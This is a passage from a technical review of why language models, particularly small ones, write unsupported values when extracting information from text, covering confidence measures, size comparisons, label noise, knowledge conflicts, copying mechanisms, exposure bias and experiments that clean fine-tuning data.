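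Qian then compared ways of deciding which items to trust. One was self-reported confidence, for which the model scored each item from 0 to 100. These scores averaged 80 to 90 or higher, but only 5 to 32 per cent of the items were correct. Another was agreement, which Qian measured by running the extraction five more times with some randomness and recording how often each item reappeared.

For vulnerabilities, self-reported confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 84 to 94 percentage points, while agreement differed from it by 16 to 21 points. The table gives a more practical comparison by showing how many percentage points precision rose when Qian kept only the top 30 per cent of items. The last column ranks items by how often their names occur in the report.

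| Model | Items | Self-reported confidence | Agreement across samples | Mentions in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Groups | 4.2 | 17.9 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 6.3 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Techniques | 6.6 | 15.3 | −3.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Groups | 31.9 | 22.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 10.9 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Techniques | 7.6 | 15.7 | −6.3 |

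Agreement helped in all six rows and worked better than self-reported confidence in five. For groups, counting mentions worked best, presumably because a report names its main subject often. For techniques, counting mentions made the ranking worse, as their standard names may not occur in the text.

Agreement shows that a model reads a text consistently, not that it reads it correctly. Qian inserted a false sentence into 45 reports. When the sentence tied a made-up vulnerability to the attack, the two cheaper models reported it in 95.6 and 100 per cent of cases. That output was false but faithful to the source, which now included the sentence. When the sentence instead stated that the vulnerability was unrelated to the case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked it to the attack in 26.7 per cent of reports and GLM-5.3-Flash in 4.5 per cent. The models' confidence in these unsupported links was above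 average on both measures.

The study's output contained so few invented strings that it provides little evidence on whether checking for agreement across samples would catch one. A small model that has learned to write "USD 3.3 billion" whenever a figure is missing might write it in all five samples.

### Whether smaller models do worse

In the audits, smaller models often have lower overall accuracy, especially without fine-tuning. But none of the size comparisons counts items absent from the document separately, so they don't show that smaller models invent more.

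In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well several open models could reproduce reviewers' records of the coexisting illnesses of 10,659 adults admitted to a hospital in Calgary, Canada. The models worked from the patients' notes, apparently without fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 3B had an average sensitivity (the same as coverage) of 0.97 but a positive predictive value (the same as precision) of only 0.4. Llama-3-70B scored 0.96 and 0.7.

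Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have an illness. At those rates, the 3-billion-parameter model would find 97 of them and wrongly report the illness in about 146 of the other 900, or 16 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter model would find 96 and wrongly report it in about 41, or 5 per cent. Someone using the smaller model to count cases would get more than twice the true number.

The model may have invented the extra illnesses, but it may also have extracted a relative's illness, a diagnosis that a doctor had ruled out, or a real illness that the chart reviewers missed. Qian's models also had high coverage and low precision but invented almost nothing, so that combination alone is not evidence of hallucination.

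The Calgary models also differ in more than size. The two Llama models belong to different releases, and Phi 4, with 14 billion parameters, comes from another developer. Phi 4 had a positive predictive value of 0.77, higher than that of the 70-billion-parameter model, but a sensitivity of only 0.81. It may simply report an illness less readily. Results varied considerably from one illness to another.

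Model family can matter more than model size. In *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,000 short descriptions of why patients in Wuhan had sought care. Each model had to identify six symptoms, using three prompts and no fine-tuning. Two trained raters supplied the reference answers. The table gives each model's best F1 score across the three prompts, averaged over the symptoms.

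| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7B: 0.85 | 8B: 0.89 | 14B: 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5B: 0.36 | 7B: 0.74 | 14B: 0.73 |
| Gemma3 | 1B: 0.51 | 4B: 0.58 | 12B: 0.77 |
| Llama2-Chinese | 7B: 0.11 | n/a | 13B: 0.27 |
| Llama3.1 | n/a | 8B: 0.40 | n/a |

The smallest model did worst in every family that had more than one, but Qwen3 1.7B still beat every model from the other families, including some with seven or eight times as many parameters. Training on Chinese text may partly explain this. Llama3.1 8B had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and the share of absent symptoms correctly left out) of 0.91, but an F1 of only 0.40. Many false reports of rare symptoms would produce that pattern, but the scores don't show whether the model invented those symptoms or misread something in the text. The scoring program also treated unreadable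 output as a report of no symptoms, so a model could appear cautious because its output was badly formatted.

Fine-tuning can close much of the gap between small and large models. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) used Japanese primary-care notes annotated by physicians. With a prompt containing 18 examples, Gemma 2 2B had an average F1 of 0.613 on 151 test notes and Gemma 2 27B had 0.863. Fine-tuning on 500 notes raised the scores to 0.822 and 0.906. The gap shrank from 0.250 to 0.084 but remained statistically significant.

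This is the cleanest of the size comparisons because both models belong to the same family and the researchers trained both on the same notes, although they adjusted all the parameters of the smaller model and only a small added set for the larger one. Many of the errors they examined involved lists that ended in a shared negation, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative." A model that records diarrhoea from that phrase has misread a word on the page, and according to the paper, even human experts would find it hard to agree on such phrases.

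## Why a model writes what the source does not say, in theory and in probing experiments

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why language models write unsupported items. A model gives some probability to every token, including wrong ones. Fine-tuning pushes it to reproduce the labels in its training data, even those the text doesn't support. Associations from pretraining on huge amounts of general text can compete with the source. And a wrong token early in the output can lead to more wrong tokens later.

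All four could contribute to the same false birth year. Experimenters try to separate them by changing one thing, such as a name in the source or a label in the training data, and observing how the output changes. Most of these experiments use question answering, so their results do not apply directly to extraction.

### Every token has some probability

A model's token probabilities come from a function called the softmax, which converts a score zᵢ for each token i:

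pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax computes probabilities from the exponentials of the scores, so every token with a finite score has a probability above zero. When the model samples tokens at random, the risk of drawing an unsupported one therefore grows with the length of the record. If that risk were 0.1 per cent at every step, the chance of at least one unsupported token in a 200-token record would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent.

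Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, removes this risk, but unsupported answers remain. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) decoded greedily with 31 models, which contradicted a statement in the prompt 24 per cent of the time on average. Conversely, Zhan and colleagues sorted a LLaMA model's errors and found no entities from outside the text, although the softmax gave every possible name some probability. We therefore need to explain what makes an unsupported token likely.

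### Learning from labels that the text does not support

Suppose that the training data for a date extractor includes many passages without a date. The annotators left the date field empty for 70 per cent of them and filled in a date for the other 30 per cent, perhaps taking it from a file name. Suppose also that nothing in the passages distinguishes the two groups. If the model gives probability p to filling the field, its average loss on that choice is

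L(p) = −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p).

The derivative, −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.3. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.61. A model that filled the field only 1 per cent of the time would have a loss of 1.39, so training would push it to fill the field more often.

If the trained model samples its output, it will produce about 30 false fills per 100 such passages. If it decodes greedily, it will produce none, because leaving the field empty has a probability of 0.7 and filling it has 0.3. This holds as long as the model makes a single choice between the two. Inconsistent labels can split the 0.7 among several answers. If the annotators wrote the empty answer as "null", "none" and "unknown" equally often, each would have a probability of about 0.23, and greedy decoding could choose a date beginning with "20", which has 0.3.

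Greedy decoding also gives no protection when the wrong labels cluster in a group of passages that the model can recognise. Suppose 40 of every 100 passages without a date are letters, and most of the wrong labels are on letters. The model then minimises its loss by assigning a probability of 0.65 to filling the field for a letter and about 0.07 for any other passage.

| Passages without a date | Number | Training labels with a date | False fills when sampling | False fills with greedy decoding |
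|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 40 | 26 | about 26 | 40 |
| Other passages | 60 | 4 | about 4 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 30 | about 30 | 40 |

Here greedy decoding produces more false dates than the training labels contained. It may also repeat the same date, because it always takes the most common continuation. Li and Liu's tuned models similarly repeated amounts of money, though that doesn't prove unsupported labels were the cause.

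The derivation assumes that the model learns the average pattern. But fine-tuning often repeats the same examples several times, and a model that memorises individual passages can reach a low loss without learning any particular rate for new ones. The 30 per cent figure therefore indicates a tendency, which can be tested by cleaning the labels, but does not predict the rate for a given extractor.

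### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the same reasoning on questions that Llama 2 7B had to answer from memory. They counted a training question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. The model has little basis for connecting such a question with its answer, but it can still reduce its loss with what they call a "blind guess", which matches the overall distribution of answers to unfamiliar questions.

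In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned separately on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions. The answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one version, and were half B and half C in the other. As new questions became less familiar, each fine-tuned model's predictions moved towards the spread of those answers in its training data. On familiar questions, both models still favoured the right letter.

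In a second experiment, which used short-answer trivia questions, Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know". The model then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, how often the model gave that answer no longer depended on familiarity. For an extractor, empty labels should probably help most on passages that really lack the information, and placing them at random may only make the model leave out more.

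The blind guess also appeared under reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase a score. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and in one version they also gave −3 for declining to answer. A random guess among four options has an expected score of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than declining, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it increasingly declined. A reward that treats an empty field as badly as a wrong value would create the same incentive to guess in extraction.

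Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it could already recall. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts. They then tested the models on other facts that the models had reliably recalled before fine-tuning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When the training data contained only familiar facts, its accuracy ended at 96 per cent.

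Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes: the model might learn to answer whether or not it has grounds to, it might run out of storage, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To compare these causes, they taught the model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had name-like labels such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on the old ones fell by 39 points for the name-like labels and by at most 4 for the codes. The number of facts was the same, so storage alone can't explain the difference. At 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the labels became more similar to real names in the model's internal representations.

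The interference result probably matters less for extraction, because the right answer is in the source, so the model doesn't have to recall it. Zhan and colleagues found some evidence for this. After fine-tuning on entity recognition, Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests answers given from memory. But its F1 on DROP, a reading test, rose from 33.2 to 58.7. Some of that gain may come from learning to give short answers, since many DROP answers are names.

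The habit of always answering is more relevant to extraction, and Kaplan and colleagues' results don't rule it out there. Their experiments measured whether a model forgot facts it had previously recalled, but a false fill occurs where there is no right value to forget. A model could keep every fact it had learned and still fill in a birth year for Dr Okoye when the source gives none, because every record in its training data had one.

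### When the source contradicts pretraining

A common way to test the influence of memory is to change a fact in the source and see which version the model reports. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer to a question everywhere in a passage. In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany, and the model still answers "Germany". They measured this with a memorisation ratio,

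M = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers),

using only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change. The models were versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and the ratio rose with size. Depending on the data, a model gave the original answer in up to 20 per cent of cases after training on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, and up to 75 per cent after training on news questions.

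The ratio was highest for passages that the model had seen in fine-tuning, so the competing memory didn't come only from pretraining. The altered passages may have caused some other errors, since human readers found the substituted answer in only 82 per cent of them, compared with 91 per cent for the originals. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave models several passages per question, and memorised answers still made up 2 to 15 per cent after every passage had been altered.

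In newer models, how often a memorised answer overrides the text varies with model size, the kind of fact and the wording. Fouilhé and colleagues tested models from 124 million to 32 billion parameters with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Across six kinds of fact, larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). The rate of memorised answers was 7 per cent for company headquarters and 58 per cent for official languages. For one 14-billion-parameter model, rewording the question changed the rate by as much as 95 percentage points. All 31 models followed the text more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the bare false statement.

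That last result is encouraging for extraction, where the source is normally a coherent document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also found that four of five models followed a single contradictory source in at least 94 per cent of cases, however strongly they had learned the original fact.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) is the closest test to extraction. It gave five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and the commercial GPT-5.2 passages that contradicted their memorised beliefs, and varied the task while keeping the facts the same. When the task was to copy out the sentence that answered a question, the contradiction had little effect, and some models did slightly better with absurd passages. When the models had to interpret the passage and choose an answer, all of them did worse. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, by about 31 points, despite instructions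 to use only the passage.

Extracting a name exactly as written is like the copying task, while inferring the country from "Lagos" is more like the task on which performance fell. The same weakness affects language models that judge outputs. In a check of 50 answers, Sun and colleagues found that agreement (kappa) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human annotators, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer, even though it matched the passage, because the passage gave dangerous dental advice.

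Documents that mix familiar and unfamiliar facts may be harder than wholly fictional ones. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced a growing share of the entities in documents and tested how well three models reasoned about the results. Accuracy fell as the share approached 50 per cent, then partly recovered as the share rose further. A contract between a famous company and an unknown one mixes facts in this way, but the test measured reasoning, not copying, and all three models were larger than the small extractors discussed here.

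Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how a frequent association can override the prompt in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their example, a model must decide whether a description fits Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, and the description states that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Einstein and relativity are linked so often in pretraining that the model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not". Across eight configurations of large commercial models and 2,925 such questions, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent. However, the theory assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. This is a strong assumption for extraction, because the text usually favours one answer clearly.

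### Removing names from pretraining

The most direct evidence that memory causes unsupported answers in small models comes from changing pretraining. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on the same texts. The standard model in each pair saw the original texts, and the anonymised model saw placeholders such as "PERSON184" instead of names. With 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the standard model answered 27.3 per cent of questions in one test from memory, and the anonymised model answered 2.1 per cent. When a passage contained the answer, the anonymised model did better, scoring 53.8 on SQuAD, a widely used reading test, against 47.7 for the standard model.

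Cohen and colleagues then gave both models a Wikipedia search tool and told them to answer only from what they retrieved, or else decline to answer. FEVER is a fact-checking test, and the other two sets contain general-knowledge questions.

| Test | Unsupported answers, standard | Unsupported answers, anonymised | Searches made, standard | Searches made, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.5% | 13.2% | 41% | 56% |
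| TriviaQA | 18.7% | 11.4% | 38% | 49% |
| FEVER | 14.9% | 8.6% | 34% | 47% |

The anonymised model also searched more often, which may account for some of the improvement. Its test input also contained placeholders, and a program put the real names back afterwards. That program can restore only names that were in the input, so the procedure itself makes some inventions harder. Other ways of corrupting the training text, such as masking random tokens, helped only marginally, which supports the idea that replacing names is what helped. But Cohen and colleagues left dates and numbers in place, so the experiment tells us little about invented dates.

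### Arbitrary labels in entity recognition

Zhan and colleagues replaced standard labels such as "person" and "organisation" with A, B, C and D, and fine-tuned eight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on the relabelled data. If the models had been relying on memorised pairs of names and labels, the change should have lowered their scores. Average F1 on CoNLL2003 fell by 0.17 points with explanations of the symbols and rose by 0.01 without them. On a corrected version of the same data, the changes were −0.04 and +0.02, respectively.

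This shows that a fine-tuned model doesn't need the familiar label words. Pretraining may still have an influence, though, because the names in the sentences stayed the same. A model can still recognise "Albright" as a person and learn to call that category B. Replacing the names as well would be a stricter test.

The errors suggest that pretraining plays a part. The annotation guidelines put "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" under "miscellaneous", but Llama 3.1 8B labelled it a location. The model also extracted "Super 12", a sports competition that the annotators had not marked. Such extra entities made up 25.2 per cent of its errors, compared with 11.1 per cent for BERT-MRC, an encoder. Omissions made up 13.7 per cent of Llama's errors and 45.5 per cent of BERT-MRC's. Zhan and colleagues attribute the wrong types to a conflict between pretraining and the guidelines, which is plausible,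 though they did not test it. All these extra entities were in the text, so the influence of pretraining showed up as over-extraction rather than invention.

### Attention heads that copy

An attention head weighs the earlier tokens and carries information from some of them to the current position. Some heads copy from the source, making a token from it more likely to appear in the output. The model's feed-forward layers store many of the associations from pretraining. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes two ways copying can fail: the copying heads may fail to retain information from the source during generation, or feed-forward layers may overwrite that information with a memorised answer.

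Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to switch models between copying and recall. They worked with Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. First they recorded each model's internal activity when a name appeared in a relevant sentence and when it appeared in an irrelevant one. The difference between the two averages gave them a vector v, and they added a multiple of it to the activity h at a chosen layer:

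h′ = h + αv

With α = 30, the vector suppressed copying. Gemma2-2B, which had almost always repeated a false answer from an authoritative-sounding sentence, now gave the memorised true answer in up to 66 per cent of cases on one question set. With α = −3, the vector increased copying, and Gemma2-2B copied a name from a vague sentence in up to 34 per cent of cases. The corresponding figures for OLMo-2 were 25 and 15 per cent.

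Copying was easier to induce than recall, since it took a smaller intervention and could be induced at several places in the input. Restoring recall worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and it sharply raised perplexity, a sign of less fluent output. This is good news for anyone who wants a faithful extractor, because an extractor should copy from its source.

The intervention shows that internal activity can control whether a model copies or recalls, but not that failed copying causes most invented items. Farahani and colleagues also told the models never to say "don't know" and to use internal knowledge if the text had no clear answer, which rules out the correct response to a missing birth year. Adjusting one head may also not work reliably. Fouilhé and colleagues describe earlier work in which "context heads" and "memory heads" swapped roles after slight changes in the degree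 of conflict.

### When an early token is wrong

During fine-tuning, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. In use, it continues from its own output, which may contain errors it never saw in training. This mismatch is called exposure bias. In the Okoye record, once the model writes a hyphen after "2019-03", it will almost inevitably add a day, because every similar string in the training data continues with one. An opening quotation mark in the birth-year field likewise leads the model to fill in a year, because an empty value is no longer a natural continuation.

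*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) gives theoretical bounds on the total error in a model's output. If the average error per step is ε and the output has T steps, the total grows in proportion to εT when errors don't cause later errors, and to εT² in the worst case. For 20 steps and an error of 1 per cent, those quantities are 0.2 and 4. This range is too wide to predict how a real extractor will behave.

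Researchers also disagree about what exposure bias is and how much it matters. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats it as a failure to generalise and doubts that teacher forcing is necessarily the cause. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found that it had a considerable effect in audio, but cites evidence that it may matter little in text.

The one direct test in extraction is old and used small networks without pretraining. *Minimize Exposure Bias of Seq2Seq Models in Joint Entity and Relation Extraction* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared a model that wrote relations in sequence with one that produced them as an unordered tree, so that an error in one relation could not affect the next. On Chinese texts, the sequential model's F1 fell from about 70 to 40 per cent as the number of relations in a sentence increased, while the tree model's improved.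 On English news, the number of relations made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues explain the contrast by the overlap between training and test relations. About 90 per cent of the relations in the English test data also occurred in the training data, compared with 30 per cent in the Chinese data. When they split the English test data, the sequential model's F1 was 90.6 on relations it had seen in training and 58.8 on new ones. The tree model scored 63.1 on the new ones. They attribute this to exposure bias, but memorising frequent relations could produce the same result without any early error. The two models also differed in other ways, and F1 doesn't separate invented relations from missed ones.

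Modern models do show a related effect. They make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Removing older steps from the prompt considerably improved Gemma3 12B's performance. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect did not depend on size among Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The tasks were long series of lookups and additions. Errors have much less room to build up in a four-field record, but they might build up in a list of 200 transactions.

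### Whether small size is itself a cause

However, larger models gave memorised answers more often than smaller ones in experiments by Longpre and colleagues and by Fouilhé and colleagues. One reason is that small models have memorised less. In Fouilhé and colleagues' test, Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any of the books, so they had no memorised answer that could conflict with the prompt.

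However, small models are worse at using the source. In Cohen and colleagues' standard models, all trained on the same 2.5 billion tokens, SQuAD accuracy with the passage supplied was 15.2 per cent at 135 million parameters and 55.9 per cent at 1.7 billion. Distance between a statement and the question about it can add to the difficulty. When Fouilhé and colleagues put unrelated prose between the two, Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters reported the statement less often. The 2.8-billion-parameter version reported it more often, and its rate rose from 29 to 93 per cent with 128 tokens of prose. Other model families did not show the same pattern.

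A model that can't find the answer may leave the field empty, choose the wrong words from the text or invent a value. The training labels influence which of these it does, and the derivation of their effect has no term for model size. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned models also differed little by size. The 3-billion-parameter Llama came within 0.3 F1 points of the 8-billion-parameter one on CoNLL2003, which has four entity types, and within 2.1 on OntoNotes, which has 18. None of these experiments trained several sizes of one model on the same records and counted how often each filled a field that should have been empty, so it remains unproven that small size causes unsupported items.

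## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

The label-noise derivation predicts that a model trained on labels the text doesn't support will learn to fill fields it should leave empty. If so, better labels should reduce false fills. Two studies come close to testing this on extractors, one using Argentine court rulings and the other using Wikipedia articles about people.

### Court rulings that lack the answer

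Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, worked with 278 Argentine rulings on traffic accidents that caused injuries but no deaths. They aimed to extract the percentage of physical and psychological disability the court accepted and the compensation it awarded. Insurers use these figures to estimate the cost of future cases.

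The rulings were long, so a search program picked out the passage most likely to contain the requested figure. It found the right passage only about 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first labels, and people corrected them against the whole ruling. A label could therefore be right for the ruling but absent from the passage used in training.

The first training set had 1,120 samples, including these mismatches. For the second, Vargas and colleagues searched each passage by hand and discarded every sample whose label wasn't in it. This removed about 23 per cent of the samples and left 861. They note that the correct label for the discarded samples was an empty one, but they didn't relabel them, and they added no other examples with an empty answer.

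Accuracy was 9.4 points higher after fine-tuning on the smaller, cleaner set. However, the test passages had been through a similar clean-up, so they contained the answers. The gain shows that the model got better at finding the right figure, but it is little evidence that the model invented fewer figures.

Vargas and colleagues tested how often the models invented items by using the discarded samples, where the right response was to extract nothing. Fine-tuning improved LLaMA-2 7B's score on these passages by 47.78 points and LLaMA-2 70B's by 7.78. The untuned 70B model already made few such errors, so it had less room to improve. Both gains correspond to whole numbers of passages out of 90, which suggests that the test had 90 passages and that the larger model improved on only seven.

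The 7B model's gain is surprising, because every example in the cleaned training data had a value to fill in. Perhaps the model learned to look for its answer in the passage, which made it less likely to invent one when the passage had none. The reported gains are over untuned models, so they don't show how much the cleaning contributed. The test passages came from the first training set, so a model trained on that set would already have seen many of them with the wrong labels.

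Some of the improvement may have come from the tuned models extracting less information. Their recall was lower than their accuracy, and Vargas and colleagues conclude that the models had become more conservative and were missing a substantial part of the usable information.

The paper's overall accuracy figures are inconsistent. With the search program included, the tuned 70B model reached 79.4 per cent. The untuned version's accuracy is 61.7 per cent in the abstract and 58.9 per cent in the conclusions, so the gain should be either 17.7 or 20.5 points, but the conclusions give it as 29.4. A newer small model, LLaMA-3 8B, scored 76.6 per cent without tuning and 77.2 per cent with it.

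Vargas and colleagues tried to flag wrong extractions by their low token probabilities, but the method failed. This is less surprising if the model has learned to fill fields even when the text doesn't support a value, because it will then give the false value a high probability.

### Kastor and incomplete records

In *Kastor*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BART-base, a 140-million-parameter model, to extract facts about people from Wikipedia abstracts, the opening summaries of articles. Each fact is a triple of a person, a property and a value, such as "Peter Woon, death year, 2014". The seven properties were name, alias, birth name, and the dates and years of birth and death.

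The labels came from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. DBpedia may list a birth date that the abstract doesn't mention, so a program checked every value and kept only those it could find in the abstract. Only 35 per cent of aliases passed, compared with 85 per cent of birth dates and 94 per cent of death years. Of 1.83 million people, 40 per cent had no values left and were removed from the data. Without this filter, about 15 per cent of the birth-date labels would have been unsupported.

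An earlier version of the system trained only on people whose remaining facts included a name and either a birth date or a birth year, so the model was never trained on an abstract that lacked this information. Kastor drops the requirement, and each training record has whatever properties its abstract supports. In a random sample of 1,200 people, only 47 per cent met the old requirement, so more than half of the new training records lacked a name or had neither a birth date nor a birth year.

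Ringwald and colleagues tested the models on 600 other abstracts. A domain expert checked every triple that a model added or left out relative to the labels. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Training records | Erroneous extra triples | Correct extra triples | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of required properties | 198 | 95 | 144 |
| Properties each text supports | 27 | 28 | 160 |
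| Properties each text supports, labels corrected by a human | 33 | 70 | 49.7 |

The labels for the 600 abstracts contained about 1,940 triples, so erroneous triples fell from about one for every ten labelled triples to one for every 70. Both models were trained with the abstract filter, so the improvement must come from allowing incomplete records. Ringwald and colleagues argue that the filter also discourages hallucination, which is plausible, but they didn't train a model without it.

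For the third model, the expert corrected a new sample of training data, reviewing only the triples on which the first Kastor model and the labels disagreed. The expert added facts that were in the abstract but missing from the labels, and removed labels that the abstract didn't support. The average record grew from 2.8 to 3.27 triples, so additions outnumbered removals. This probably explains why omissions fell by more than two-thirds while erroneous triples stayed near 30.

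The paper's omission rates rise from 0.006 to 0.01 over the same step. These rates are probably mistaken, because the false-negative rates elsewhere in the paper fall from 3.95 to 1.31 per cent, in line with the counts.

### The errors that remained

The expert sorted the erroneous triples into nine classes. The last column of the table shows whether the paper's examples meet the definition of an unsupported item.

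| Error class | Example | Unsupported? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual hallucination | Birth year 1944 for an actress whose abstract gives no birth year | Yes; false fill |
| Abusive completion | "May 2014" becomes 2014-05-14 | Yes; invented day |
| Illogical and abusive completion | "7 october 2019" becomes "2019-october 2019" | Malformed here; other cases include impossible dates |
| Wrong value | A rapper's real name appears as his alias | No; misplaced text |
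| Minor typographic issue | "Françoise" becomes "Fran%C3%A7oise" | No; encoding error |
| Stuttered generation | "Mao Ichimichi Mao" | No; repeated text |
| Incomplete context | "Mariano Garchitorena" without "y Chereau" | No; shortened name |
| Larger context | "Lenilson Batista de Jesús" instead of "Lenílson Batista" | No; too much text |
| Mixed context | "Stephen Ann Kennedy", from the names of Stephen Edward Smith and his wife, Jean Ann Kennedy | Yes; no such person in the text |

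Most of the old model's errors were wrong values, though it also produced many factual hallucinations and shortened names, so the fall from 198 to 27 includes many errors that were not inventions. The new models were more likely to complete a partial date than to invent a whole value. The record's design may encourage this even with cleaner labels, because it has one field for a full date and another for a year, and "May 2014" fits the date field only if the model adds a day.

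Ringwald and colleagues then tried to filter out the remaining errors with two entailment models, one of them built to check triples. Neither performed well on the triples the expert had judged. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that these models don't suit names and dates, where an error of one day or a missing surname can make a triple wrong.

### Missing labels and unsupported labels

In *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber (2024) tested two models that classify relations instead of writing them out, and reported no hallucination rate for either. They use "hallucination" to mean a fact that appears in a training text but has no label, as happens when a language model writes a text from a list of facts and adds some of its own. The study therefore doesn't support the claim in *Kastor*, which cites it as evidence that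 noise in training data directly affects how often small models hallucinate in entity recognition.

In their best-controlled experiment, they deleted one label from every training text that had at least two, which removed 28 per cent of all labels. Recall fell from 93.0 to 73.9 per cent, while precision fell only from 93.1 to 91.4. They also trained one model on a poorly labelled set of longer documents and another on a corrected version of the set. The model trained on the poor labels learned to leave facts out. Its recall was 29.6 per cent, compared with 68.8 for the other model, but its precision was about five points higher.

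Missing labels therefore mainly cause omissions. This fits the Kastor result, in which adding missing facts reduced omissions but not erroneous triples. Unlabelled facts of types the model didn't have to extract lowered recall by only about two points.

Rogulsky and colleagues had more success with entailment models than Ringwald and colleagues did. Their best model reached an F1 of 92.2 at detecting whether a text contained facts missing from its labels. Half the test texts contained such additions, and each addition was a whole fact, which is easier to detect than an invented day in an otherwise correct date.

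Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, studied REBEL, a dataset that pairs short texts with facts from a database and has both missing and unsupported labels. In a hand check of 50 texts, about 44 per cent of the labelled facts were not in the text. When Josifoski and colleagues annotated 360 other texts from REBEL, about 93 per cent of the original labels matched their annotations. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the true share of unsupported labels is unclear.

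To get cleaner data, they started with sets of facts from the database and had a GPT-3.5 model write a text for each set that expressed only those facts. They then compared two versions of T5-base (about 220 million parameters) that differed only in training data.

| Training data | Precision on synthetic texts | Precision on hand-annotated REBEL texts |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 49.1% | 76.1% |
| Synthetic texts | 92.1% | 53.0% |

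On the hand-annotated REBEL texts, the model with the cleaner training labels was much less precise. Some of this may reflect the difference between the two kinds of text, but Josifoski and colleagues also offer an explanation relevant to false fills. In the synthetic data, nearly all the information in a text can be written as a database fact. Real texts contain sentences such as "He plays the guitar", in which "he" may not match anyone in the database. A model that has learned to extract everything will still try to produce a fact, and any fact it produces will be wrong. They recommend adding training texts that contain information that can't be written as a database fact. Kastor's predecessor had a similar gap in its training data, since the labels had passed the filter but every record had both a name and a birth date.

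### Empty answers and negative examples

The most direct remedy is to train the model to return nothing when asked for something that isn't in the text. *UniversalNER* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this with LLaMA-7B. ChatGPT first listed the entities in about 46,000 passages, along with their types, such as "person" or "medical condition". Each training question was then about a single type. Some questions were about types that ChatGPT hadn't listed for the passage, and the correct answer to these was an empty list.

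Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of the model on seven test sets. The version trained without empty answers had an average F1 of 31.5. Training with empty answers for absent types raised the average to 47.7 when they chose those types at random, and to 53.4 when they chose common types more often.

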